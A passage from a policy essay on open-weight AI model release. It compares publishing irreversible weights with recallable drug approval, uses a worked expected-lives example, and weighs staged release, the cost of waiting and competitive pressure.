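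Stocks of a withdrawn drug eventually run out or expire, but copies of a model file do not. Licence terms offer little protection. The Centre for Future Generations points to the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a ban in the licence. Casper and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that hosting sites can struggle even to identify models that break the sites' rules. The remaining option is to protect the targets of misuse, for example by fixing software flaws or screening DNA orders.

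Staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access so that they can fix weaknesses, then letting vetted defenders retrain the model to build protective tools. Vetted researchers would study the model's internals, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Each stage should begin only if the evidence supports it, and the process can stop before publication.

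Thinking Machines argues that hosted retraining provides most of the benefits of openness. It sells such a service, so it has an interest in the claim, and the service does not help a hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere. A period of monitored access without detected misuse is weak evidence of safety, because a serious attacker has good reason to wait until the weights are released. The early stages of release are more useful for strengthening defences than for measuring how many people would misuse the model. The company acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

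### How much evidence to require, and the cost of waiting

Because a published model cannot be recalled, publishing it requires stronger evidence, and how much stronger depends on how long the harm would last. In another invented example, publishing a model's weights would save 10 more lives a year than hosting it, for ten years. There is also a chance *p* that publication would cause 100 deaths a year, which anyone watching would discover after one year. The three choices below assume that a year of hosted testing would also reveal the danger.

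| Choice | Expected lives saved over ten years | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release a product that the maker can recall | 100 − 190*p* | 90.5 |
| Publish the weights now | 100 − 1,000*p* | 50 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 90 − 90*p* | 85.5 |

The recallable product is worth releasing unless *p* exceeds about 53%, but publishing the weights now does net harm if *p* exceeds 10%. The FDA can reasonably approve a drug with more doubt about its safety than a developer should accept before publishing weights, because a drug can be withdrawn. Natalizumab's manufacturer, for example, could stop selling it within months.

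Testing first is better than publishing now when *p* is above about 1.1%. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, that threshold rises to about 2%. Below the threshold, the benefit lost by waiting a year outweighs the danger avoided. A developer that can show its model is weaker than others already available should therefore not have to wait a year.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, which favours caution. But people who would have benefited in the meantime cannot get that time back, and a model that is useful today may be obsolete by the time it is released. Defenders lose time as well, and Thinking Machines argues that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant.

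Regulated companies make the same complaint about the FDA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study that projects open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run, though the Centre acknowledges that evidence on open-weight models is limited. Even if open-weight models proved as valuable, delaying one would forfeit only its advantage over the open models people already have, and only for the length of the delay.

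Competition strengthens the case against waiting. If another company will publish an equally capable model in a year, the first developer's choice affects only that year. Publishing now then saves 10 − 100*p* lives, so waiting is better only if *p* exceeds 10%, not 1.1%. But the developer can use the higher threshold only if it knows its competitors' plans, and each developer has an incentive to assume that another is about to publish.

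The benefit lost by waiting also depends on how long the tests take. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls on researchers to establish the minimum information that makes a test worth running, and to find less burdensome tests that work equally well. In the example, a test that gave the same answer in a month would lose less than one life's worth of benefit, and would be worth running if *p* were above about 0.1%.
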